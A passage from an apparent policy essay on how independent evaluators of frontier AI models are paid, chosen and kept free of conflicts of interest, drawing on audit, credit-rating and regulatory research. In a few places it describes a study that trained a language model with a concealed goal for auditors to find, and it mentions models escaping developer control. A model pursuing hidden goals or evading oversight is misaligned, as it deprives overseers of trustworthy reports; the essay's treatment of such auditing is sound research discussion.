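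Most outsiders would probably trust the November assessment less if they learned that someone who wrote its conclusions hoped to work for Anthropic. They would mind much less if that person had only checked some statistics. METR's test accounts for this by including what each person contributed, and a disclosure without that detail is of limited use to readers.

Other professions have fixed rules for people who discuss a job with a company their work affects. American accountants who are discussing a job with a client must tell their firm and stay off the client's audit until the talks end. It is a crime for officials in the executive branch of the US government to take part in a matter that affects the finances of a company with which they are negotiating a job.

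Such a rule would have had a drawback for METR, because its team at Anthropic was so small that losing one person could have removed a large part of its capacity. The evaluator could instead have postponed the talks until METR had published.

Good pay makes evaluators less tempted to move to a developer. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but a developer can also offer shares, and METR has none to give. In an invented example where both employers pay $400,000 a year and the developer adds $500,000 a year in shares, an evaluator would still make $500,000 more a year by moving.

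### Competitors, relatives and donors

AEF-1's ban on control covers only the developer whose model the evaluator is testing. Bak-Coleman points out that OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaching section 2.2, and vice versa. Such an evaluator would have a reason to judge the rival developer too harshly, which could mislead the public as badly as leniency.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, one of the four outside assessors that OpenAI announced in November 2026. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns those shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not forbid the arrangement. Owning shares does not necessarily give Anthropic control of Goodfire, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic has any say in Goodfire's work.

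The Forum's September letter partly closes this gap, because it objects to ownership by frontier companies in general. It doesn't settle Goodfire's case, since it does not define "owned" and a minority investor may own too little to count. A percentage threshold would help. Another option is the rule that the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology use when they write treatment guidelines. They treat a tie to the maker of a competing drug as relevant, and a panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

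Bak-Coleman also imagines a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. No specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal the family connection. The general duty would reveal it if the founder took that duty seriously, but a rule against conflicts should not depend on the good faith of the person who has the conflict.

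Bak-Coleman's criticism about donors is harder to answer. On Bak-Coleman's reading, AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Suppose a donor gives an evaluator $5 million a year and owns $2 billion of a developer's shares. A report that lowered the share price by 10% would cost the donor $200 million, or 40 years of donations. The evaluator's managers can work this out even if they never discuss it with the donor.

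Section 2.4 is worded broadly enough to cover such a stake, but only if the evaluator knows about it and considers it relevant. Private shareholdings are often secret, so evaluators would have to ask donors about them. A workable rule might require donors who supply more than 5% of an evaluator's income to state whether they hold a substantial stake in any frontier developer. Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. That removes the donor's personal profit, but the donor may still want the charity to have more to spend, just as the OpenAI Foundation's directors might want more for the foundation.

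Declaring a conflict of interest cannot remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the condition on shares but does less well on independence, because it uses free tokens and needs Anthropic's permission to do this kind of work at all.

Adan and colleagues treat such dependence as a question of who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access that an evaluation needs. In the twelve African evaluation projects they examined, groups that designed their own tests but did not control these resources were at most partly independent. This finding follows partly from the paper's definitions, under which an evaluator is fully independent only if it can keep working without a provider's approval. But the definition is sensible, because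 an evaluator that might lose its access has a reason to avoid displeasing the provider, even if its staff own no shares in the company and want no jobs there.

### Two panels of scientists

Members of the UN's scientific panel on AI don't need developers' permission to work, so their conflicts of interest come mainly from their careers and funding. In September 2026, Ahmed reported in Byline Times (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged conflicts of interest.

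The General Assembly resolution that created the panel in August 2025 requires its members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts. It also allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. This limit stops one university from dominating the panel, but members at twenty universities could still have the same donor.

Ties through donors are weaker than ties to a company. A scientist whose grant came from an early investor in Anthropic may not know what the investor owns, and the investor may want stricter regulation of AI. But if several members depend on one group of donors, they may share its view of which dangers matter most. Members' separate declarations would hide this pattern unless somebody combined them. The UN could publish a table of the members' main funders and how many members each supports.

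European rules are stricter on paper. The EU AI Act requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. This includes competitors, a gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. Members may not take instructions from anyone and must publicly declare their interests. The AI Office must also set up procedures to prevent and manage conflicts.

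These rules could still miss the donors in the UN case, because a foundation whose founder owns AI shares is not a provider. Whether a member has to declare the foundation's grants depends on what the declaration form covers. The requirement of independence from providers also doesn't specify how long ago a member must have left one. The AI Office has also considered what to require of outside firms that test the riskiest general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the Office held on these firms' qualifications and independence.

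The EU panel has up to 60 members and the UN's has 40, so recusal is much easier for them than for METR's small team. Either panel can ask a member with ties to Anthropic to leave the room during a discussion of the company and still have dozens of experts left.

### When a declaration makes advice worse

Declarations of interest are supposed to help readers discount biased advice. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jar more closely, sent them suggestions.

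Advisers who were paid for the accuracy of the estimates suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were high suggested about $20, and about $24 when the experimenters told the estimators about this incentive. These estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough. They made larger errors than the estimators who didn't know about the conflict, and their advisers earned more.

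Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have warned their audience, and they may also exaggerate because they expect the audience to discount their advice. Either could apply to an evaluator. After disclosing that a colleague is in talks with a developer, the rest of the team may feel they have dealt with the problem.

The effect is probably weaker for AI evaluators than for the advisers in the experiment. An evaluator has a reputation to lose, and specialists can compare its conclusions with any evidence it publishes. But redactions weaken this check. Readers of a redacted report, much like the estimators, know the adviser has seen more than they have and must guess how far to discount the advice.

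Later experiments were more encouraging. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, with real money at stake. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, so that they could report having none. Voluntary disclosure had a similar effect.

The two results are compatible because the advisers in the earlier experiment could not avoid their conflict. Evaluators can avoid some conflicts by postponing job talks, refusing consulting work and declining gifts, and a duty to publish such conflicts may lead them to do so. But they cannot undo a past job at OpenAI or a brother's job at Anthropic. Disclosure cannot deter those conflicts and might make the evaluators' advice worse, so recusal is the better remedy.

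The timing of disclosure also matters, because a conflict first disclosed in the final report has already had its effect. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) includes conflicts of interest among the matters a developer and an evaluator should settle in their agreement. The two parties could publish a list of conflicts when the work starts and update it within a week of any change. An evaluator thinking of contacting a developer about a job would then know that the contact would soon become public.

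### Do overseers go easy on future employers?

The closest parallel to an evaluator who joins a developer is a credit-rating analyst who leaves an agency to work for a company they rated. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia compared such analysts' ratings with those that other agencies gave the same companies. Before switching jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings, but there was no sign that they inflated the ratings of other companies.

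If AI evaluators behaved the same way, recusal would be enough. A METR evaluator in talks with Anthropic could evaluate OpenAI's models until the talks ended, and METR would keep an experienced staff member.

Research on patent examiners suggests that conflict-of-interest rules can take effect too late, after an official has already favored a future employer. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other prospective employers, and it was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The patents also seemed to be of lower quality, since later patents cited them less often.

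An examiner can therefore start trying to please prospective employers before any job talks begin, when there is nothing to declare. This is more worrying in AI, where a handful of companies build the most advanced models. Almost every evaluator might want to work for one of them someday, and an evaluator who recused themselves from all possible employers would have no companies left to evaluate.

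*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Overall, the evidence suggested that those who later joined private law firms enforced the law more aggressively to show off their skill, rather than being lenient in the hope of a job, though there were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington, DC.

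The difference probably lies in what the new employer wants. A law firm that defends companies needs people who know how to fight a case, and it doesn't lose money when a lawyer it might later hire wins one for the government. A company gains directly when the analyst rating its credit is lenient. AI developers have some of both motives. Their safety teams need people who can find dangerous flaws, so an evaluator can impress them by finding one, but the developers also gain if the evaluator doesn't disclose it publicly.

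An ambitious evaluator might therefore show the company a serious flaw in private but describe it mildly in the published report. The analysts and lawyers could not do this as easily, because ratings and court cases are public. Outsiders could detect this only by comparing the private findings with the published ones.

### Waiting periods and who has to keep them

A waiting period applies even if an evaluator hasn't started job talks with a company, so it can restrain people who only hope for a job there. In the earlier invented example, a $3 million job outweighed an expected penalty of $1 million and a $40,000 reward for honesty. Suppose that each year of delay makes money worth 10% less to the evaluator, and that the chance of the company still wanting them halves each year. After a one-year wait, the prospect of the job is worth $1.35 million, still more than the $1.04 million total of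 the penalty and reward. After a two-year wait, it is worth about $608,000, so the evaluator does better by being honest.

Governments usually choose shorter periods. A senior American bank examiner who has recently been responsible for a bank must wait one year before working for it. In a passage that Gyges quotes, Dario Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies and compared them to bank supervisors. Applying the comparison consistently would mean giving the evaluators the same waiting period.

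A private evaluator could not easily make departing staff wait before joining an AI developer. METR, for example, is based in California, where the law voids most contracts that stop people from taking another job after they leave. METR could pay departing staff to stay away from developers for a year, but they could refuse the money if a developer offered more.

Under American accounting law, if a company appoints a chief executive or top finance officer who worked on its audit in the previous year, the audit firm cannot audit the company. The accountant is free to take the job, but the company must then find a new auditor.

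Copying this rule directly would be dangerous in AI. A developer that disliked a tough evaluator could disqualify the whole organisation by hiring one of its staff. With only a few qualified evaluators in the world, this could be cheaper than fixing the problems the evaluator found. It would be safer to let the evaluator continue and impose requirements on the developer instead, such as announcing the hiring and letting a second evaluator recheck the parts of the assessment that the new employee had worked on.

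### How many experts would be left?

METR lists 27 technical staff on its website. If a third of them (an invented share) had worked for a frontier developer in the previous four years, banning them would leave 18. A ban on anyone with a close friend at a developer could leave very few. Strict rules like these would often exclude the people who know which of a company's safeguards are weakest, so the remaining evaluators could be honest but easy to fool. Bentham ranked moral aptitude first, but evaluators must also be able to find the danger to be of much use to the public.

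Evidence from drug regulation suggests that excluding experts with conflicts of interest sometimes does less harm than people fear. In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (2006), Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings of expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration. At least one person disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only about 1% of members recused themselves. Excluding everyone with a conflict would not have changed the outcome of any vote they studied. This weakens both the case for exclusion and the case against it, though the study could not show how members with conflicts influenced the others during discussion.

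Some ties matter more than others. Genevieve Pham-Kanter, in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), found that members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review tended to vote in the company's favor, while members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. If this holds for AI, an expert who has consulted for four developers may be a safer choice than one who has worked only for the developer under review, even though the first has more ties to declare.

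An evaluator can often use an expert's knowledge without giving the expert a say in the verdict. A former Anthropic engineer could tell METR's team which internal records to request and how staff get round a safeguard, while other people judge the records and write the conclusions. The team can use the engineer's suggestions fairly safely because it can check whether the records exist, but it should be more careful if the engineer advises against looking somewhere.

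## Who should pay evaluators, and who should choose them?

Most conflict-of-interest rules cover an evaluator's side benefits, such as a job or shares, but ordinary income can do the same damage. When a developer chooses and pays the evaluator, an evaluator who wants more work has a reason to write a mild report, even if nobody offers a bribe. Bentham's junction of interest with duty would require a contract under which the evaluator profits most from an accurate report.

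### Bentham's prison contractor

Bentham designed such a contract for the panopticon. In his letters on the prison, published in 1791, a private contractor runs it for profit and so has a reason to save money on food and medicine. To counter this, Bentham proposed a kind of life insurance. The government would estimate how many prisoners were likely to die in a year and pay the contractor a fixed sum for each expected death. At the end of the year, the contractor would pay back the same sum for each prisoner who had died.

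Say the sum is £10 per death and the government expects ten deaths, so the contractor starts with £100. If six prisoners die, the contractor keeps £40. If fifteen die, the contractor hands back the £100 and another £50. Nobody has to work out whether better care would have saved a particular prisoner, which a contractor could dispute for years.

The scheme works because deaths are easy to count and hard to hide. It does much less to protect prisoners from cold and hunger that they survive. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the general problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). When a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, paying for those parts draws effort away from the rest.

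Very little of what an AI evaluator produces is easy to count. The evaluator judges how dangerous a system is, and often nobody learns whether that judgment was right. Evaluators paid for each flaw they found would report long lists of trivial ones. Paying for accuracy requires a second measurement to compare with the first, an approach four economists tried with pollution auditors in India.

### The auditors of Gujarat

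In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and send the results to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system over two years. The sample was 473 plants in the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, which funds studies of development programmes. The economists put 233 of the plants under new rules and left the rest under the existing ones.

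Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants no longer chose their own. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, enough to cover proper measurement and a modest profit. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the plants, chosen at random. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reporting, which the researchers judged by comparing the auditors' readings with the engineers'.

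Auditors under the old system failed to report most violations. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles of soot and dust), but Duflo and colleagues found that the true figure was 59%. The auditors' readings bunched just under the limit, as they would if people were writing down whatever number would pass.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. So, as Bentham would have predicted, the reform didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

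The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move a plant from the middle of the range past roughly 8% of the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity and tended to save such penalties for extreme cases.

Every plant under the new rules got random assignment, central payment and the risk of a repeat check together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed or whether part of the reform would work alone. Counting the later bonus, the reform acts on three terms in the condition for honest reporting, R + qF ≥ kG. Random assignment and central payment reduce what the company can pass on to the overseer (k), repeat checks raise the chance of discovery (q), and the bonus raises the reward for honesty (R). The bonus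 was introduced separately, but by then the auditors had also had a year to get used to the other changes, so its effect can't be isolated either.

This matters for AI because repeat checks are the hardest part to copy. If they caused most of the effect in Gujarat, a central fund and a lottery might achieve little without them. Some evidence suggests that who pays matters by itself. *The Integrity of Private Third-party Compliance Monitoring* (Short and Toffel, 2016) found that auditors of working conditions in factories reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because customers may be more willing to pay for audits of factories they already suspect.

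### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors who wanted to read the ratings used to pay for them. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Between those years, the two largest agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

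Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that when investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. Once issuers paid both agencies, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The timing suggests that issuer payment caused the increase, as does the finding that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had a greater conflict of interest, because it expected a higher fee or the borrower was weaker.

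A higher rating can still be correct. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. One plausible reason is that issuers tell an agency more when they are paying it. The two findings are compatible, since an agency could learn more from its clients and also favour those that pay it the most. AI evaluators face a similar trade-off, because a developer may share its records more readily with an evaluator it chose.

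Payment by a rating's readers does not guarantee neutrality either, because an investor who already owns a bond would like it to have a good rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found preliminary evidence that paying clients' investment positions bias ratings, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors who scrutinise the ratings.

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop around for the agency that will rate them highest, but denies that stopping them would be enough to make ratings more accurate. An agency that gets its work by lottery has no reason to inflate an issuer's rating, but it may also have no reason to work hard. Bentham's salaried judge, who gained nothing from either delay or speed, had the same problem.

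The United States nearly tried such a system. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, credit rating agencies gave their highest ratings to bonds backed by bad mortgages. In May 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken and Roger Wicker that would have created a board to assign an agency to each new bond of this type. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in December 2012, held a public discussion in 2013 and never adopted the system.

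Critics had argued that agencies with a guaranteed share of the work would have less reason to do it well, and that investors might treat an assigned rating as government-approved. The first objection is also serious for AI. The Senate's plan addressed it by letting the board consider an agency's past accuracy. That is feasible for bonds because some default every year, revealing which agencies were wrong.

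### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's largest arrangement with an outside evaluator has the features that Duflo and colleagues removed in Gujarat. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will attack the models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended, and test the safeguards against misuse.

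Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The $2 billion is not a fee from Anthropic, because the money is for building capacity and half of it is Accenture's own.

Even if all of Anthropic's share went to Accenture, it would come to about $200 million a year, while Accenture's yearly revenue is around $70 billion. Losing the contract would barely affect Accenture, whereas losing a client that size would badly hurt a small evaluator. The loss might matter much more to Faculty's managers than to Accenture as a whole.

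Accenture has a larger business interest in Anthropic's Claude models than in the evaluation work. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture formed a joint business group built around Claude and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture's evaluators concluded that Claude was too dangerous for business use, its consultants would have to explain that finding to customers they had persuaded to buy Claude.

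US rules prohibit auditors from having this kind of relationship with a client. In 2004, an SEC judge barred the accounting firm Ernst & Young from taking on new publicly traded audit clients for six months because it had audited the software company PeopleSoft while its consultants worked with PeopleSoft to sell and install the software. If the same rule applied to AI evaluators, Accenture would probably have to choose between evaluating Claude and selling it.

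Accenture still has some advantages as an evaluator. It announced a similar deal with OpenAI a week before its deal with Anthropic, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025), so it could sell ChatGPT to customers who lost confidence in Claude. This may reduce its bias towards Anthropic, since Pham-Kanter found that drug advisers showed no bias towards a company when they also had ties to its competitors. Accenture has also watched many businesses use these models, which a small nonprofit has not. It is a reasonable choice for testing whether safeguards work in an office, but a poor one for the final verdict on whether a model is safe.

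Stanciuc reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, while saying that the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting that the arrangement isn't ideal. But it is one of the few organisations that could create a pool, by paying its $1 billion into a fund that somebody else controls and inviting its competitors to match it.

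### Verifiers who compete for customers

Several American proposals would give private evaluators an official role without changing who pays them. The idea comes largely from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the safety results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which one.

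*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which a developer that met a licensed body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that has turned the idea into model legislation.

Fathom's version gives certified companies a "rebuttable presumption" of having taken extra care, which means a court would assume they had unless the person suing proved otherwise. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* summarises a discussion in which Fathom's speaker said the licensed bodies would assess things such as child safety, data privacy and whether people can control a system.

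Ball favors competition because he thinks a single government regulator would be a monopoly, and monopolies are slow. He also thinks every profession that AI threatens, including doctors, lawyers and teachers, would press that one agency to restrict products that compete with them, and that several private bodies would be harder to capture at once. He adds that government agencies adopt new technology late and that Congress underfunds even popular work. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has support from both parties for enforcing limits on AI chip exports but works with old computer systems and too small a budget.

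These are fair criticisms of government, but developers would still choose and pay their verifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, objects that this gives verifiers a financial reason to keep their standards low.

Letting people choose who evaluates them can go wrong, as vehicle emissions testing in New York shows. The state licenses private garages to do the tests, and drivers choose which garage to use. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel examined 28 million of these tests in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars more often and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Although the state set the standard and licensed the testers, competition rewarded garages that broke the rules.

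Ball compares private governance to bank supervision, whose history gives another warning. American banks can choose between supervisors by changing the type of licence they hold, and the Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised. In 2007, the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to it from a supervisor with a tougher reputation. Countrywide was close to collapse within a year, and Congress abolished the Office in 2010. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and a government that reviewed the private bodies closely could withdraw licences from lax ones. But the government would need much of the expertise that the proposal assumes it lacks.

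No state yet runs a full version. AI Frontiers gives the position as follows:

| Place | Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 813, which would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body | Failed in the 2026 session |
| Connecticut | A pilot with up to five approved verifiers, whose certificates help a company in court without fully protecting it | Law since spring 2026 |
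| Virginia | A state commission to study the model | Ordered |
| US Congress | The FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |

California's legislature had already passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans but doesn't require an audit. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

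Any of these measures could adopt the cheapest part of the Gujarat reform by adding one clause. Connecticut, for example, could let its consumer-protection department assign one of the five verifiers to each company that applies. The companies would still pay, but no verifier could win business by being lenient.

### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers prefers an alternative, compulsory liability insurance. A developer would need a policy covering the harm its models might do, and the insurer would set the price based on its assessment of the risk. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money.

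Of the current proposals, this is closest to Bentham's prison contract. It rewards accuracy in both directions, since an insurer that exaggerates the danger loses customers to a cheaper one. It also gives the insurer, which has money at stake, a reason to send in competent evaluators and pay them for finding problems.

Insurers may do more for safety than their customers would. In an example from a post by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a homeowner who fireproofs a house gets nothing for also protecting the neighbours, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street gains from every house it persuades people to fireproof. An insurer that covered several AI developers would similarly have a reason to pay for research that made all their models safer.

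Prison deaths were frequent enough for Bentham to correct his estimate every year, but AI catastrophes are too rare for an insurer to do the same. An insurer could undercharge for ten years, pay its managers bonuses on the profits, and discover the mistake only when a claim bankrupted it. It also loses nothing from damage above the policy limit. Suppose an accident has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $2 trillion of damage. Preventing it is worth about $2 billion a year to the public. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $5 billion expects to lose only $5 million a year from it, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

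Insurers don't seem eager for the work either. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models a company runs or whether its safety controls exist, so they can't tell careful customers from careless ones. Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had learned to price the risk but not to check their customers' precautions.

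CSIS focuses mainly on the thousands of businesses that use AI. Insurers could more easily inspect a handful of developers, particularly if the law made access a condition of coverage. But if no insurer would offer enough cover, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban. To avoid that, the legislature would have to lower the requirement or provide the insurance itself.

Trout (2024) proposes a public scheme that avoids this. Developers would pay an agency a fee for each training run above a certain size, and the scheme would also support safety research. Trout recommends basing the fee on "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. This is easier to measure than danger. But if the fee depended only on effective compute, a developer could not lower it by being more careful or by persuading an evaluator that its model was safe. That would help keep evaluators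 independent, but it would give up most of what makes insurance attractive.

Developers could also spread the risk among investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds, and suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount as a condition of a licence. Investors would receive regular payments but could lose their money if a defined disaster happened. The bonds could raise more money than a single insurer would risk. Someone would still have to decide whether the disaster had occurred, and the bondholders and the victims would want different answers.

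### A common fund

A levy with random assignment would copy Gujarat most directly. Developers would pay into a fund by law, in proportion to their size or computing power, and an independent office would use the money to send evaluators to each of them. No developer could reward an evaluator with another contract or punish it by withholding the fee.

Funding evaluators is easier than deciding who should choose them. If five developers each paid the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest alongside Accenture, the fund would have $1 billion a year. METR recently raised $71 million in six months, which is about a seventh of that annual rate.

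An American example shows that an industry can pay for its own scrutiny without controlling it. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the work of auditors. It funded the Board with a compulsory fee on listed companies, which they owe even if they dislike an inspection. The Board has only two of the Gujarat features, central payment and repeat checks, because it doesn't choose a company's auditor.

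Direct public funding would also avoid having developers pay their evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute is funded this way, as is METR's work for the EU's AI Office. But governments may be lenient with companies they want to succeed, and a legislature can cut an agency's budget to punish it for an unwelcome report. A levy fixed in law is less exposed to such cuts because nobody has to vote for the money each year. Ball thinks charities could amply fund private oversight bodies without taxes or developers' fees, but some likely donors own stakes in AI companies.

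| | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who could recheck the work | What an accurate evaluator gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Lottery | Central pool | Independent engineers | A bonus |
| Accenture contract | Developer | Developer and Accenture | Anthropic's other evaluators, if it lets them | Reputation |
| Licensed verifiers | Developer, from an approved list | Developer | The licensing authority | Its licence, at the risk of losing customers |
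| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through the premium | Insurer | More work from insurers who want to avoid losses |
| Levy with assignment | Lottery or rota | All developers | A second team, paid by the fund | A bonus, if anyone can measure accuracy |
| Direct public funding | Government | Taxpayers | Another public body | Little beyond salary and reputation |

### What a lottery cannot do for AI

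Gujarat had hundreds of plants, but perhaps half a dozen companies build the most advanced AI models, and not many more organisations can evaluate them well. Anthropic's October list named METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with Hugging Face and several others in early discussions. The evaluators also have different skills. If only three are qualified to check a model for biological dangers, one may have staff in job talks with the developer and another may be busy, which leaves the lottery with only one to choose from.

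A rota with exclusions would be more practical. The office running the fund would keep a list of qualified evaluators for each type of danger and send the next one that had no serious conflict of interest. The developer would be giving people it hadn't chosen access to its most valuable secrets, so it should be able to object on grounds of security or conflict of interest. The office would decide whether the objection was valid, because otherwise a developer could object to everyone except the evaluator it wanted.

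A dishonest evaluator is also harder to catch when it completes few assessments. If an auditor visits thirty plants and reports that every one is just under the limit, the results look suspicious before anyone repeats a measurement. An AI evaluator that completes three assessments a year, each of a different model with different methods, will never produce a pattern that clear.

AI evaluators also have no equivalent of the engineers' instruments. Two competent teams can examine the same model and honestly disagree about whether it could escape its developer's control. A bonus for agreeing with the second team would make matters worse, because the safest way to earn it is to guess what most evaluators would say and report that.

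Others can still check parts of an evaluation. A second team can rerun a test, check that the report matches the records, and count how many of the planned experiments the first team carried out. Evaluators can also assign probabilities to outcomes that will later be known, such as whether anyone breaks a new safeguard within three months. Over dozens of predictions, an evaluator that is always too optimistic will score worse than one that isn't.

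Evaluators can also be tested on a model whose fault the tester already knows. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to have a concealed goal, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. Such a test measures skill much more than honesty, because the teams had every reason to report what they found. To test honesty, a fund would have to include a faulty model in an evaluator's ordinary work without warning, which would require the developer's help and strict secrecy.

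The fund should therefore pay a fixed fee for the overall judgment and limit any bonus to the parts someone can check. Given Holmström and Milgrom's warning, the bonus should also be small, or evaluators will focus on the tests that are easiest to repeat and neglect dangers nobody can measure yet.

Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could close a plant. An evaluator's report on an American developer currently goes to the company's own board and perhaps to the public, and no agency can stop a release because of it. Changing who pays evaluators should still make their reports more truthful, but plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because a truthful report could lead to their electricity being cut off.

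## Who should be able to remove an overseer?

An evaluator that is paid from a common fund and assigned by rota can still lose its place if the developer can dismiss it. Regulators whom a president can dismiss and directors whom investors can force out have the same problem. Bentham relied heavily on dismissal to keep officials honest, so it matters a great deal who holds that power.

### Dismissal without a trial

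Bentham's *Constitutional Code* let an official's superiors, the legislature above them, and the voters above the legislature dismiss that official. Voters elected only the legislators, but they could also remove many other officials, including ministers and judges, without waiting for a term to end or proving that the official had committed an offence.

Bentham wanted trials for corrupt officials too, but a court can punish only a specific, proven offence. A safety inspector may be lazy, easily flattered or incompetent without breaking any law. Trials are also slow. After the House of Commons impeached Warren Hastings, the former governor of Bengal, his trial lasted from 1788 to 1795, when the House of Lords acquitted him. A dismissal can take effect the same day, and because it is milder than prison, people are more willing to use it.

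The power to remove an overseer helps the public only if whoever holds it wants what the public wants and can tell good work from bad. Bentham tried to meet the first condition by making voters the final judges. Turner, in *The Rise of Liberal Utilitarianism*, describes this accountability as Bentham's way of making government serve the universal interest rather than that of a person or group. Bentham meant publicity to meet the second condition by showing voters how officials performed.

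The first condition failed in England in 1686, when James II wanted to appoint Catholic army officers despite a law against it. He dismissed several judges who would not support him, and 11 of the 12 who then heard the test case ruled in his favour. Parliament later protected judges from the Crown by letting them keep their posts during good behaviour. Bentham preferred to let the public dismiss them.

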